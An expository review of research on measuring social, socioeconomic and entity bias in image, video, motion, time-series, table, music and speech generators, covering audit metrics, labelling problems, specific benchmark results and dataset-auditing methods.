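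Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, added clothing and accessories to occupation prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored the gender skew on a scale where 0 is an even split. Adding a scarf raised the score for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while a briefcase reduced the skew for secretaries and other jobs that lean female.

The authors emphasise cases in which a combination amplifies bias, but their averages show changes in both directions. The overall average score for the occupations in their main comparison was 0.69 both with and without the additions. For nurses the score fell from 0.97 to 0.63, and for secretaries it rose from 0.59 to 0.68. An audit that reported only the overall average would miss these changes.

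Hat colour alone changed the skew. Black hats increased it for designers, and green hats increased it for assistants but reduced it for farmers and guards. Some effects have a plausible source in the data. For example, blue hats increased the skew for physicians, which may reflect pictures of surgical caps. The effect of green hats on assistants has no such obvious explanation.

The associations of single words don't reliably predict those of their combinations. CLIP encodes "pink" close to images of women and "hat" close to images of men. Li, Chang and Chen took the prompt "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", which tends to produce women, and removed the part of selected words' encodings that points towards "woman". Doing this to "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference. The person looked male only when they did it to the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat".

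They attribute this to information spreading between neighbouring words, so that "a" and "pink" carry some of the meaning of "hat". When they changed both phrases at once, the model drew a hat with nobody wearing it. The encoding of "woman" also carries the information that the picture contains a person, and their edit removed that information too.

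## Measured bias in generated images and video

To measure bias, researchers write prompts that leave a trait unspecified, generate many outputs for each prompt, label that trait in each output, and compare the resulting proportions with a reference distribution. The choice of prompts, labels and reference distribution can change the result as much as the choice of model.

### From outputs to a score

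Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, measured racial disparities in the output of three models. They used 50 prompts naming an occupation, 50 naming a place, such as "A person from Baltimore", and 50 naming a surname. They asked for plain, ID-style portraits, which are easier to label, and generated 100 images per prompt with each model. A vision-language model labelled each person White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other, and the team compared the shares with US census data for the same occupation, place or surname.

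They summarised the gap as the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of group x in the outputs and Q(x) is its share in the reference. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose 100 images show 70 White, 5 Black, 15 Asian and 10 Hispanic people, and the reference shares are 60, 15, 5 and 20 per cent. Each group's share differs from its reference share by 10 points, so the distance is ½ × 0.40 = 0.20. To match the reference, 20 of the 100 images would have to show someone from a different group.

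Some distance arises by chance. With 100 images, a model whose true shares matched this reference exactly would still score about 0.06 on average. The distance also does not show which groups appear too often, so it is useful only alongside the shares.

The average distance was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

### Why the reference matters

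Suppose women are 10 per cent of the workers in an occupation and 30 per cent of the people in a model's training images, and the model shows women in 20 per cent of its outputs. That is 30 points too few compared with equal shares, 10 points too many compared with the workforce, and 10 points too few compared with the training data. The shortfall from the training data is called bias amplification. All three comparisons are correct, but they don't determine which reference a developer should use.

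The same problem affects the ranking of real models. Stable Diffusion 3.5's outputs were furthest from US census demographics, partly because they showed many Asian people, and Mucher and colleagues point out that they look more like the world's population. The model also produced darker and more varied skin tones than the other two. It would rank last for a US buyer who wanted images that match the country's population, but might rank first for a buyer who wanted a range of skin tones.

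Demographic accuracy can also be a poor goal. About 5 per cent of American lawyers are Black, so a model that matched that figure would be accurate but still show few Black lawyers. Mucher and colleagues leave the choice of goal to schools and other institutions that buy these systems. De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFUSIONWORLDVIEWER*, leave it to individual users. Their tool displays the gender, race and age of the people a model generates and lets users adjust the proportions.

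*MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) looks for bias without using population statistics. A language model writes variations of a prompt, and the method then finds variations that no generated image resembles and images that resemble no variation. For "a photo of a nurse", it found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made mostly greyscale pictures and that Flux Schnell often added a face mask, neither of which a count of women and men would detect. However, the method uses the language model's variations as its reference, and these may also be biased.

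A test of the method ranked occupations from most to least biased and compared the ranking with US employment statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72 when the method used CLIP to compare images and text, and 0.63 and 0.62 with two other encoders. An earlier method had reached 0.68, so changing the encoder affected the result more than changing the method.

### Labelling people by machine

Mucher and colleagues had two team members label 300 of the images by hand. The two people had a kappa of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with the machine, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Agreement on who looked Hispanic was only 0.463, and the machine often applied that label to people the human labellers considered White. The distances for prompts with a large Hispanic share are therefore less reliable than the rest.

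Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, left out the Hispanic category because Hispanic people have no single appearance. They tested their labelling model on 1,000 generated images that ten trained annotators had also labelled. The model labelled race correctly 74.3 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 98.6 per cent after they fine-tuned it on photographs of faces. A study that uses an untuned model may therefore mislabel the race of about a quarter of the people it counts.

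Labelling errors distort the figures for small groups most. If 20 of 1,000 images show Black people, a labeller that wrongly calls 2 per cent of the others Black will add about 20 more, doubling their measured share. The errors can also be biased. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found significant gender bias in three gender classification algorithms.

Even accurate labelling raises ethical objections. A generated person has no identity for a label to match, and sorting faces into races treats identity as something visible. Most of these studies also allow only two genders. Researchers who label people reply that they need some categories to count who is missing, and that the labels describe how an image looks to viewers. Mucher and colleagues also argue that American law treats classifying people to detect discrimination differently from classifying them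 to hand out benefits.

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but lighting and shadows affect it, and it cannot distinguish groups with similar skin.

### The first large audits

Two studies from 2023 served as models for later work. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 10 prompts and compared occupations with census data. They also examined how people, clothes and buildings changed when a prompt mentioned America or Africa. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues generated 30 images for each of 146 prompts and found that the occupations most skewed in the images tended to be the most skewed in US employment. Cohen and colleagues later used the *Stable Bias* method for comparison.

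### What recent models show by default

BiasIG is much larger, with 47,040 prompts and eight images for each. Luo and colleagues tested eight open models released between 2022 and 2024. They compared images from occupation prompts with US labour statistics, and images from other prompts with the world's population. Most models were fairly balanced between women and men on average, but not between racial groups.

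The overall scores for prompts that leave a person's traits open ranged from 82 to 89, where 100 is a perfect match with the reference. The formula rescales cosine similarity and is lenient, so the scores make the match look closer than it is. If half the people in the reference were women, a model that drew only women would still score 85.

A good average gender balance can also hide extreme results for single occupations. For *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) generated 66,240 images of people in 92 roles with four models: FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. Depending on the model, 98–100 per cent of the dancers were women, while 98–100 per cent of the politicians and 94–100 per cent of the mechanics were men.

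The researchers also varied the scene. Some prompts gave only the role, some placed it in a related setting, and some placed it in an unrelated one, such as a doctor exercising in a park. The gender shares for these roles hardly changed, and dancers were still almost always shown as women in unrelated settings.

Kolli and colleagues summarised all 30 attributes they recorded with a score that is 0 when every label is equally common and 1 when only one label appears. For a trait with two labels, a nine-to-one split scores 0.53. With all roles pooled, the average score rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When the score was calculated for each role and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings therefore made different roles look more alike, but did not make images of the same role more uniform on average. The score measures only how concentrated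 the labels are, without comparing them to a population, so uniformity in whether welders wear gloves counts the same as uniformity in dancers' gender.

### When the prompt contradicts the stereotype

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well users can override a model's default by asking for something else. It used three versions of each prompt: a neutral one, one that requests the stereotype and one that requests its opposite. For example, "a mover helping with relocation" becomes "a man mover" or "a woman mover". Qwen-Image generated three images for each version.

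The neutral images showed the stereotype 52 per cent of the time and the opposite 5 per cent. A second automatic judge put these figures at 37 and 3.5 per cent. Neither pair of figures is an estimate for ordinary prompts, because the team started with 4,705 sets of prompts and kept only the 1,831 for which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. By the main judge's ratings, the model leaned that way on about a third of the original sets.

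When all three images from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97 per cent of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54 per cent of explicit requests for its opposite. Of the images requested to show the opposite, 31 per cent showed the stereotype instead. Every image the team sampled for the "woman mover" showed a man. Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to choose the prompts, had an even larger gap between the two rates, 58.6 points, where its own default was strongest.

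Luo and colleagues similarly found that models could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a White wife. Naming one trait in a prompt can also change another in the image. SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, showed women in 51 per cent of its images of tennis players, but in only 35 per cent when the prompt specified East Asian players and 22 per cent when it specified South Asian players.

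### Photos, storyboards and comics

Most bias tests use single photographs. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, compared photographs with storyboards and four-panel comics. Each of their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, describes two people without specifying which one has a certain trait or role. For example, a prompt might describe a truck driver and an optometrist who are both asked to help with an event, without specifying which one fails to help. The researchers judged by hand whether each image matched the stereotype, reversed it or did neither.

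Four proprietary models from OpenAI and Google produced the stereotyped answer in 25.9 per cent of photos. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. It was 7.2 points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones.

The paper's results for each model show that the opposite answer became more common too. These are the averages across the four models and two languages, which differ slightly from the headline figures:

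| Format | Stereotyped | Opposite | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% |

A comic has to give two people different parts in a story, while a photo can show them standing side by side, so people will see more stereotypes in the comics than in the photos. But the models' preference for the stereotype was weaker in comics. Among the images that showed either answer, the stereotyped share was about 70 per cent in photos and 54 per cent in comics. In English comics, the two answers were almost equally common, at 42 and 41 per cent.

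The stories also contain bias that these counts don't measure. In the comic, the truck driver failed to help because of confusion or incompetence, while the optometrist was too busy to help.

### Wealth, class and skin tone

Socioeconomic bias is harder to measure than gender bias because a portrait may not show how much money someone has. Dai and colleagues used 73 sets of prompts about socioeconomic status. Judges could recognise both the requested stereotype and its opposite in at most 12 per cent of cases, and they saw neither in more than 70 per cent of neutral images. A low score on such prompts therefore does not show that a model avoids the stereotype.

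Researchers can test which other traits change when a prompt mentions money. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, found that all three image systems they tested associated poverty with dark-skinned men. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, measured the link between income and skin tone in newer commercial systems. They requested ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, each "from a high income family" or "from a low income family", and obtained 2,515 usable images. GPT-5 mini then rated each face on the Monk skin tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

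| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Tones 1–5, high income | Tones 1–5, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 98% | 60% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91% | 65% |

The occupations were the same in both groups, so differences between jobs cannot explain the shift. Prompts that also specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup reduced the gap slightly in all three generators, but the reductions could be due to chance. Most of the low-income portraits still had skin in the lighter half of the scale, so darker skin was rare overall and appeared mostly in the low-income portraits.

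In an earlier test on photographs of real people, GPT-5 mini was off by an average of 0.93 steps, compared with 1.46 for 60 volunteers. Random errors of this size would largely cancel out over hundreds of portraits, but systematic errors would not. For example, if GPT-5 mini also associates poverty with dark skin, worn clothing could lead it to choose a darker tone. The study also has no prompts that leave out income, so its results don't show whether the accountant a model generates by default looks more like the rich one or the poor one.

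Income may have less effect when a job only implies it. Mucher and colleagues compared the skin tone of people labelled Black in Flux Schnell's occupation images with the median earnings for each job and found no statistically significant relationship.

BiasIG includes "rich" and "poor" among 12 pairs of opposite descriptions. Luo and colleagues calculated a factor that rises above 50 when a model shows a group too often for one word and too rarely for its opposite, and falls below 50 when it shows the group too often for both. All eight models scored between 62 and 66. A general shortage of images of some groups would push the factor below 50, so the researchers conclude that the models have learned associations between groups and status. The factor combines wealth with looks and personality, so it does not measure bias about wealth separately.

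Homes and possessions get less attention in these benchmarks. Half of Maurya and colleagues' prompts specify a plain background, which excludes the home. Park and colleagues noticed, though, that models repeatedly drew North Korean defectors in worn-out or military-style clothes and placed some Korean stories in Western or overly traditional East Asian surroundings.

### Names, nationalities and places

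Mucher and colleagues tested directly for entity bias by using surnames and places in prompts. Models did well with surnames that strongly suggest a national origin. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", the distance from the census was below 0.1 in all three models. They did worse with surnames such as "Charles", which many Black Americans have, and showed too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5 per cent. Its largest gaps were for surnames and places where that share was over 40 per cent, and its images for "A person from Baltimore" contained far too many White people.

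The team also measured how much the faces generated for each prompt resembled one another compared with other faces. Imagen's faces for "Kim", "Nguyen" and "Tran" were unusually alike, even though the racial shares for "Kim" were close to the census.

The language of the prompt also affects how models depict nationality and culture. *SoS* (2026) tested seven models on 171 cultural identities in 14 languages. Six of the seven responded strongly to the language itself, rather than the meaning of the prompt, in at least two languages. This tendency often accompanied stereotyped images. Someone who asks in one language for a person from another culture may therefore get a picture shaped by the culture associated with the prompt's language.

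BiasIG and IMPLICIT-Bench have no category for brands or landmarks, so a model's score on either would not drop if it gave every office worker the same company's laptop or put the Eiffel Tower in every picture of France. A method that starts without fixed categories, like that of Cohen and colleagues, could in principle detect such patterns.

### Bias in video

An audit of generated video has to combine many frames into one result. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) generated 3,660 five-second videos with OpenAI's Sora. They encoded 20 frames from each video with CLIP, averaged the encodings, and measured whether videos of a group were closer to pleasant or unpleasant videos. They report the difference between two groups in standard deviations and count anything above 0.8 as large.

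Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, by 1.54, which served as a check on the method. The association was also stronger for European Americans than for African Americans, by 1.13, and for women than for men, by 1.07. The racial difference was 1.41 among men and not significant among women.

CLIP has its own biases, which could account for part of these differences. The team's method agreed closely with human ratings of pleasantness for ten categories of images (a correlation of 0.91), but CLIP's measurements could still be racially biased.

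Across 17 occupations, the strength of Sora's association between a job and men correlated at 0.93 with men's share of that job's workforce. The equivalent correlation for White people was 0.83. The videos thus reflect real differences between jobs, but these correlations do not show whether the videos exaggerate those differences.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines a later stage of training, in which developers often fine-tune a video model with a reward model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. The researchers asked for "a person" doing each of 42 activities, such as baking or driving, and compared the videos generated before and after this tuning. They used three vision-language models to label 16 frames per video because a single model sometimes reported attributes that weren't there.

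The preference data favoured images of White people, and the reward models trained on it exaggerated this bias. Tuning passed it on to the video model. Tuning also increased the share of whichever gender the reward model scored higher. It made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which improves the video but also makes stereotypes more stable. Because the researchers tuned the model themselves, these results are stronger evidence that tuning causes the bias than a comparison of finished products would be.

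### Older and newer models

Between 2022 and 2024, open image models became more balanced in gender but not in race. Luo and colleagues' results for the prompt "an attractive person" illustrate this, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the oldest model:

| Model | Women | White | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90% | 79% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69% | 95% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 83% | 100% | 100% |
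| Stable Cascade | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Playground 2.5 | 65% | 98% | 100% |

All four newer models showed a smaller majority of women and a larger majority of White people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 86.6 overall on open prompts, in the middle of the eight models. Stable Diffusion XL scored 89.3, but three faster versions derived from it scored 85.8 to 87.8, so a developer who switches to a faster version can lose some of the improvement.

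Results for later models are no better. Dai and colleagues rated how strongly neutral images showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.22, and OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2 scored highest of the four models tested, at 3.49. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored lowest, at 3.16, but returned no image for 21 per cent of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. In Park and colleagues' test, GPT-Image-2 produced fewer stereotyped storyboards than GPT-Image-1.5 in both languages, but more stereotyped comics.

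Differences in how well models follow prompts complicate these comparisons. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6 per cent of its images and Stable Diffusion 3 in 78 per cent, and a model that fails to draw the requested scene may not show the stereotype either. The two older open models in Park and colleagues' study gave neutral results 93.6 per cent of the time, largely because they could not follow the prompts. On such a test, a model can appear to become more biased just because it gets better at following prompts.

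## Bias in text-to-data systems for molecules, motion, time series, tables and sound

Bias tests for generated images and video mostly count the people who appear, which can't be done for a molecule or a price series. Text2Data warns of socioeconomic and entity biases in outputs that include both of these. For such data, entity bias is easiest to understand as a skew in which companies, performers or kinds of molecule the dataset includes. Socioeconomic bias can arise when wealth or status affects whose movements, music or share prices are recorded in the dataset.

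### How Text2Data uses unlabelled data

Wang and colleagues deal with the shortage of captions by training Text2Data in two stages. In the first, the model learns from every item with an empty caption, which teaches it the overall distribution p(x). In the second, it learns p(x|c) from the captioned items alone, under a constraint:

minimise L₂ subject to L₁′ ≤ ξ

L₂ is the average squared error of the model's noise estimates when it receives the captions. L₁′ is its error on the same items without their captions. The limit ξ is the lowest caption-free error from the first stage, multiplied by a factor that loosens the limit slightly.

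The constraint is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of L₂ + λL₁′. The weight λ grows when the caption-free error exceeds the limit, or when learning the captions would raise that error too quickly. Otherwise λ is zero, and the step only trains the network to learn the captions.

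Salesforce says the resulting model stays close to its "originally learned distribution". That distribution includes any skew in the unlabelled data, so the constraint probably preserves the skew. If nine in ten unlabelled price series rise, a model that drifted towards an even split would fit the data less well, and the constraint would push it back. This is an inference from the method, and Wang and colleagues do not test it.

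The constraint may also protect rare items poorly, because it limits an average. If one type of item makes up 1 per cent of the captioned data and the model's error on it doubles, the average error rises by only about 1 per cent. Items without captions have even less protection, since L₁′ does not include them. The method relies on the captioned items resembling the rest, but people may caption familiar items first.

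Some evidence suggests that the first stage preserves variety. With captions for 2 per cent of the motion data, Text2Data scored 9.26 for output diversity, compared with 8.84 for a model trained only on the captioned items. But this score measures how much the movements differ from one another, not whose way of moving they resemble.

### Molecules

The molecules come from QM9, a public dataset of small organic compounds. Wang and colleagues used 130,831 of them and wrote captions about six properties, including heat capacity and polarisability (how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons).

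QM9 contains molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms, which can only be carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine. Aspirin has 13 non-hydrogen atoms and penicillin contains sulphur, so both fall outside the dataset. The molecules come from a computer-generated list of possible structures, so QM9 does not directly reflect which diseases or products chemists have had money to study. Socioeconomic bias is therefore hard to find in this dataset. Its clearest skew is towards small molecules made of a few elements.

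One example caption describes a molecule with a heat capacity of −0.11. Real heat capacities are positive, so the number must have been rescaled, probably relative to the other molecules in the dataset. A request for "a very high polarisability" would then mean very high for QM9, which a chemist who works with larger molecules might not expect.

### Human motion

For motion, Wang and colleagues used HumanML3D, which has 14,616 recorded movements and 44,970 descriptions. The dataset has no labels for the performers' age, gender, weight or height, so a developer cannot tell from it alone how many performers belong to each group.

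In *Generating Attribute-Aware Human Motions from Textual Prompt*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) recovered some of this information from the original recordings. They combined nine collections into a new dataset, HumanAttr, which includes each performer's age and gender. About 6,400 of its movements come from four collections for which they used HumanML3D's descriptions. All the performers in those four were aged 15 to 55. The largest of the four, KIT, had 55 performers, 90 per cent of whom were aged between 18 and 45.

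A model trained mostly on recordings of young and middle-aged adults has few examples of how a child or an 80-year-old gets out of a chair. Given the prompt "a person stands up", it will tend to generate the movement of a young or middle-aged adult. The HumanAttr dataset covers a wider range, from ages 5 to 88, but it has few movements by children. Only one of its nine collections includes anyone under 15. That collection contains 362 of the dataset's 18,199 movements, and adults performed some of those.

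Processing can remove differences that the recordings do contain. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shape My Moves* that text-to-motion methods usually convert every performer to one standard body before training. The model then generates the same run for a tall, heavy person as for a short, light one. When animators transfer the movement to another body, its limbs may pass through each other or its feet may slide.

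Liao and colleagues instead generate a body shape and a movement together from a description of both. Because existing datasets contain few body types, they added artificial ones during training. They had no recordings of people with those bodies, so they could only train the model to keep bone lengths constant and prevent the feet from sliding. This makes the movement more physically plausible, but it can't teach the model how people with those bodies move.

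Asking for a style is not a reliable substitute. *IAM* (2026), a paper on generating body shape and movement from text, notes that style-based methods mix up the effects of age, gender and body shape with those of style. Wang, Xu and colleagues add that in widely used style datasets, a single actor performs all the styles. A "childlike" walk in such a dataset is an actor's impression of a child, and a model trained on it may learn a stereotype.

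### Price histories

Wang and colleagues cut the opening prices of 24 assets into 210,964 windows of 120 days. The assets are 20 companies, two cryptocurrencies (Bitcoin and Ethereum) and two stock-market indices, though they call all 24 stocks. One of the companies is Salesforce, their employer.

The windows must overlap, because separate windows would require about 25 million days of prices, or more than 4,000 years of trading for each asset. If a new window starts every day, the windows cover about 35 years per asset, which is plausible for this list.

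With one-day steps and about 252 trading days a year, a listing of D days supplies D − 119 windows:

| Time listed | Trading days | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 15,120 | 15,001 |
| 10 years | 2,520 | 2,401 |
| 2 years | 504 | 385 |

A firm listed for 60 years therefore supplies about six times as many examples as one listed for 10, and 39 times as many as one that disappeared after two.

The choice of companies adds to this skew towards survivors, because the developers collected prices up to July 2023 for assets that were still trading. This excluded any company that had gone bankrupt and left the market by then. For example, today's General Motors first sold shares in November 2010, after its predecessor went bankrupt in 2009, so a series that starts with that sale includes the recovery but not the collapse.

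This is a form of entity bias, and it could mislead someone who uses the generated series to test an investment strategy. The series would include too few collapses, so the strategy would look safer than it is. Drawing the same number of windows from each firm would correct the weighting, but correcting the shortage of collapses would require adding failed companies.

Wang and colleagues also rescaled the prices with min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range:

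x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

They do not specify which prices the minimum and maximum come from, and the choice affects what the model can learn about a company:

| Prices that set the range | What scaling removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One 120-day window | Price level and the size of the swings | The shape of the curve |
| One asset's whole history | Differences in price level between assets | Long-term growth, with a growing firm's early windows near 0 and its later ones near 1 |
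| All 24 assets | The unit of currency | Differences in price level between assets |

One of the paper's sample captions describes a series with a mean of 0.0000312, which rules out the first option, scaling each window by its own range, for that series. A window scaled that way has to contain a 1, so its mean can't be below 1/120, or about 0.008. If all 24 assets shared a range, most company shares would fall in a narrow band near zero, because Bitcoin traded above $60,000 in 2021. The price level alone could then reveal what kind of asset a series came from. None of the three options changes how many windows come from each firm.

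The developers' tests would be unlikely to reveal these problems. They judged quality by plotting generated and real series together and looking for overlap, so a model that reproduced the skew perfectly would do well. They also kept 20 per cent of the data for testing but did not explain how they split it. If they split the overlapping windows at random, about 96 per cent of the test windows would share 119 of their 120 days with a training window. Good results would then be weak evidence of how well the model handles other companies.

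### Text and tables for training other models

Developers also use language models to write training examples for other systems. A skew in those examples can pass into a classifier whose users never see the examples.

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for news articles in the style of the New York Times on 26 topics in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. When the prompt gave only the newspaper and the topic, an automatic classifier placed 68.01 per cent of the articles in North America and 0.69 per cent in Africa. Some of this skew is expected because the newspaper is American, as are some of the topics, such as the Affordable Care Act. The figures therefore do not measure how much ChatGPT adds to the newspaper's own focus on North America.

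To remedy this, Yu and colleagues added randomly chosen details to each prompt, including a location, a subtopic and a writing style. Classifiers trained on the resulting articles, which were more varied, were more accurate than those trained on articles from simple prompts. They could also match the simple prompts' results at 5 per cent of the cost of querying ChatGPT. The articles were still much less varied than real ones, with a vocabulary of 21,400 words compared with 70,800.

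The added locations also produced false stories. One sample article describes New Zealand's state governments implementing the Affordable Care Act, though New Zealand has no state governments and the Act is an American law. Another reports on Japan's "federal budget". Both would count as improvements in balance if it were measured by counting locations, even though they describe other countries as if they were governed like the United States.

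A generated table can also be skewed in how its columns combine. Suppose women make up half of the people in a real table and high earners make up 20 per cent. A generated table can match both figures even if every high earner in it is a man. Checking one column at a time would miss this, so an audit has to compare combinations of columns with those in the real data.

Testing the models that developers train on the generated data also helps. In *SynthTextEval*, Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) provide a toolkit that does this for text and list two earlier toolkits with fairness tests for tables. In one case study, they generated artificial clinical notes, trained a model on them to predict diagnosis codes, tested it on real notes, and compared its errors by patients' race and gender. One of their measures, equalised odds, requires the model to have the same rates of correct detections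 and false alarms for every group.

Hospitals might want artificial notes because real ones identify patients, so Ramesh and colleagues also generated notes with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise during training. This gave the best privacy but made the notes less useful for training. The loss of usefulness could be greater for small groups because the model has fewer of their records to learn from, so a developer should check accuracy for each group as well as overall.

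### Music and speech

In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) examined 152 papers that introduce music datasets totalling over a million hours of audio. They found that about 14 per cent of the music comes from the Global South, in which they include Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East. Their regional table lists 6,128 hours of European music and 27.5 hours of African music, although Africa has more people than Europe.

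The hours in that table add up to only about 11,500, roughly 1 per cent of the total. The regional shares therefore describe only the music that the team could assign to a region, and the rest could have a different mix. Even so, the gap of more than 200 to 1 between Europe and Africa is too large to be a small labelling error.

Wealth and popularity do not fully explain which music the datasets include. The 50 most-viewed American songs had 149 billion YouTube views, compared with 2.4 billion for the 50 most-viewed European songs, yet the datasets contain under 1,000 hours of American music. Mehta and colleagues attribute this partly to copyright, because much European classical music is free to use.

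Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias beyond Borders*, measured the outputs of the commercial music generators Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion. They collected profiles of about 9,300 artists from 79 countries and used Google's Gemini to turn them into style descriptions and lyrics. They then generated about 73,000 tracks from these and compared them with about 93,000 real tracks by the same artists.

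They encoded the tracks with three audio models and measured the distance between generated and real music for each region. The distances were generally largest for African and Southern Asian music and smallest for North American music. They also compared the generated tracks in the six worst-scoring regional genres with real pop and rock. For five of the six, Mureka's output was closer to pop and rock than to real music of the requested genre. Suno's versions of opera and ghazal, a form of sung poetry, were closer to pop than to real music of those genres.

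Exceptions to the regional pattern suggest that the amount of music available online is a likely cause. K-pop scored nearly as well as mainstream genres, while Australian pub rock scored poorly despite coming from a rich country. The companies do not publish their training data, so Solak and colleagues could not check this directly. Gemini may also have caused some of the mismatch if it described unfamiliar styles less accurately.

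The audio models used for measurement can also be biased. Mehta and colleagues found that 67.5 per cent of the training clips for PANNs, one of the three models in the later study, contain guitar, piano or drums, while fewer than 3 per cent contain sitar, tabla, accordion or bagpipes. PANNs may therefore measure differences in Indian classical music poorly. The other two models gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible, but their training data could have the same gap. Listeners also confirmed that some regional tracks sounded closer to mainstream music, though the team had selected those tracks as clear examples.

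A large amount of captioned speech can still cover only a narrow range of voices. Wang and colleagues describe speech as a field with plenty of labelled data and cite LJ Speech, which contains about 24 hours of audio. All of it comes from one woman reading English aloud, so a model trained only on LJ Speech learns from only one accent. To measure accent bias in a text-to-speech system, an auditor could request the same sentences in several accents and ask native listeners whether each one sounds right. Transcription software is a weaker test because it may transcribe some accents more accurately than others.

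### Improper requests

Motion generators can produce violent movements, which matters more when a robot carries them out. In *Human Motion Unlearning*, De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2025) classed 7.7 per cent of the HumanML3D motion dataset and 14.9 per cent of the Motion-X dataset as toxic. Kicks and punches were common, and the Motion-X figure also includes martial arts such as kung fu and taekwondo. Removing all of these motions would remove martial arts traditions along with the violence, so a safety measure could introduce cultural bias.

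De Matteis and colleagues modified existing models that build movements from a fixed set of learned codes. Without retraining the models, they replaced the codes that appear much more often in toxic movements than in safe ones. The distance between the outputs of one model, MoMask, and real toxic movements rose from 0.96 to 12.43, close to the 13.64 of a version trained without toxic movements. The distance for safe movements rose slightly, from 0.064 to 0.077.

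This approach treats a kick as harmful wherever it occurs. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, point out that kicking a ball and kicking a person can involve almost the same movement. Their filter starts with written rules about what to avoid and whom to protect. For each rule, the generator produces an unsafe movement and a safe alternative. When the prompt or a camera indicates that a rule applies, the filter checks whether the movement being generated is tending towards the unsafe version and, if so, steers it towards the safe one. Across four generators, the filter reduced dangerous events by up to 90 per cent and left 88–100 per cent of harmless movements intact. The team also tested it on a humanoid robot, which punched towards an object but switched to a safe movement when a person was present. The filter still depends on someone having written the right rule and on the camera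 recognising the person.

Molecule generators raise a dual-use concern because a tool that helps chemists find useful compounds could also help someone find harmful ones. Wang and colleagues did not test a safeguard for molecules or either of their other outputs.

With voice generators, the main concern is impersonation. Checking the text is not enough, because harmless words can still deceive when spoken in an imitated voice. Some providers ask for proof of the speaker's consent before copying a voice, which can prevent an imitation. Some add an inaudible watermark so that software can identify the recording later, but this helps only after someone has made an imitation. Neither Mehta and colleagues nor Solak and colleagues tested safeguards against imitating a singer's voice, because both groups studied which music the systems represent.

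## Auditing training datasets

A dataset audit is a systematic examination of what a training dataset contains. Because the data was public, Mehta and colleagues could count the hours of African music in music datasets, and Girrbach and colleagues could count the crime words in LAION's captions. Web datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. Spending one second on each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion image-text pairs would take about 185 years. Auditors therefore read samples, search for words, or use software to pick out what they are looking for, and each method misses different things.

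### Reading samples and counting words

Looking at randomly chosen items is the simplest method, and it can reveal problems nobody thought to search for. It works poorly for rare content. If one image in 1,000 is violent, an auditor who looks at 10,000 images will see about 10 that are violent. If a dataset of 5.85 billion images contains 2,000 of a particular kind, an auditor who looks at 10,000 has a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing even one, and would need to look at almost 9 million for a 95 per cent chance.

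Counting words in captions covers far more of a dataset with little effort. An auditor can search LAION's text without downloading any images. But the count only finds what people wrote in the languages the auditor searched. Seshadri and colleagues found that most captions for male mechanics don't mention gender, so a search for "male mechanic" would miss those captions.

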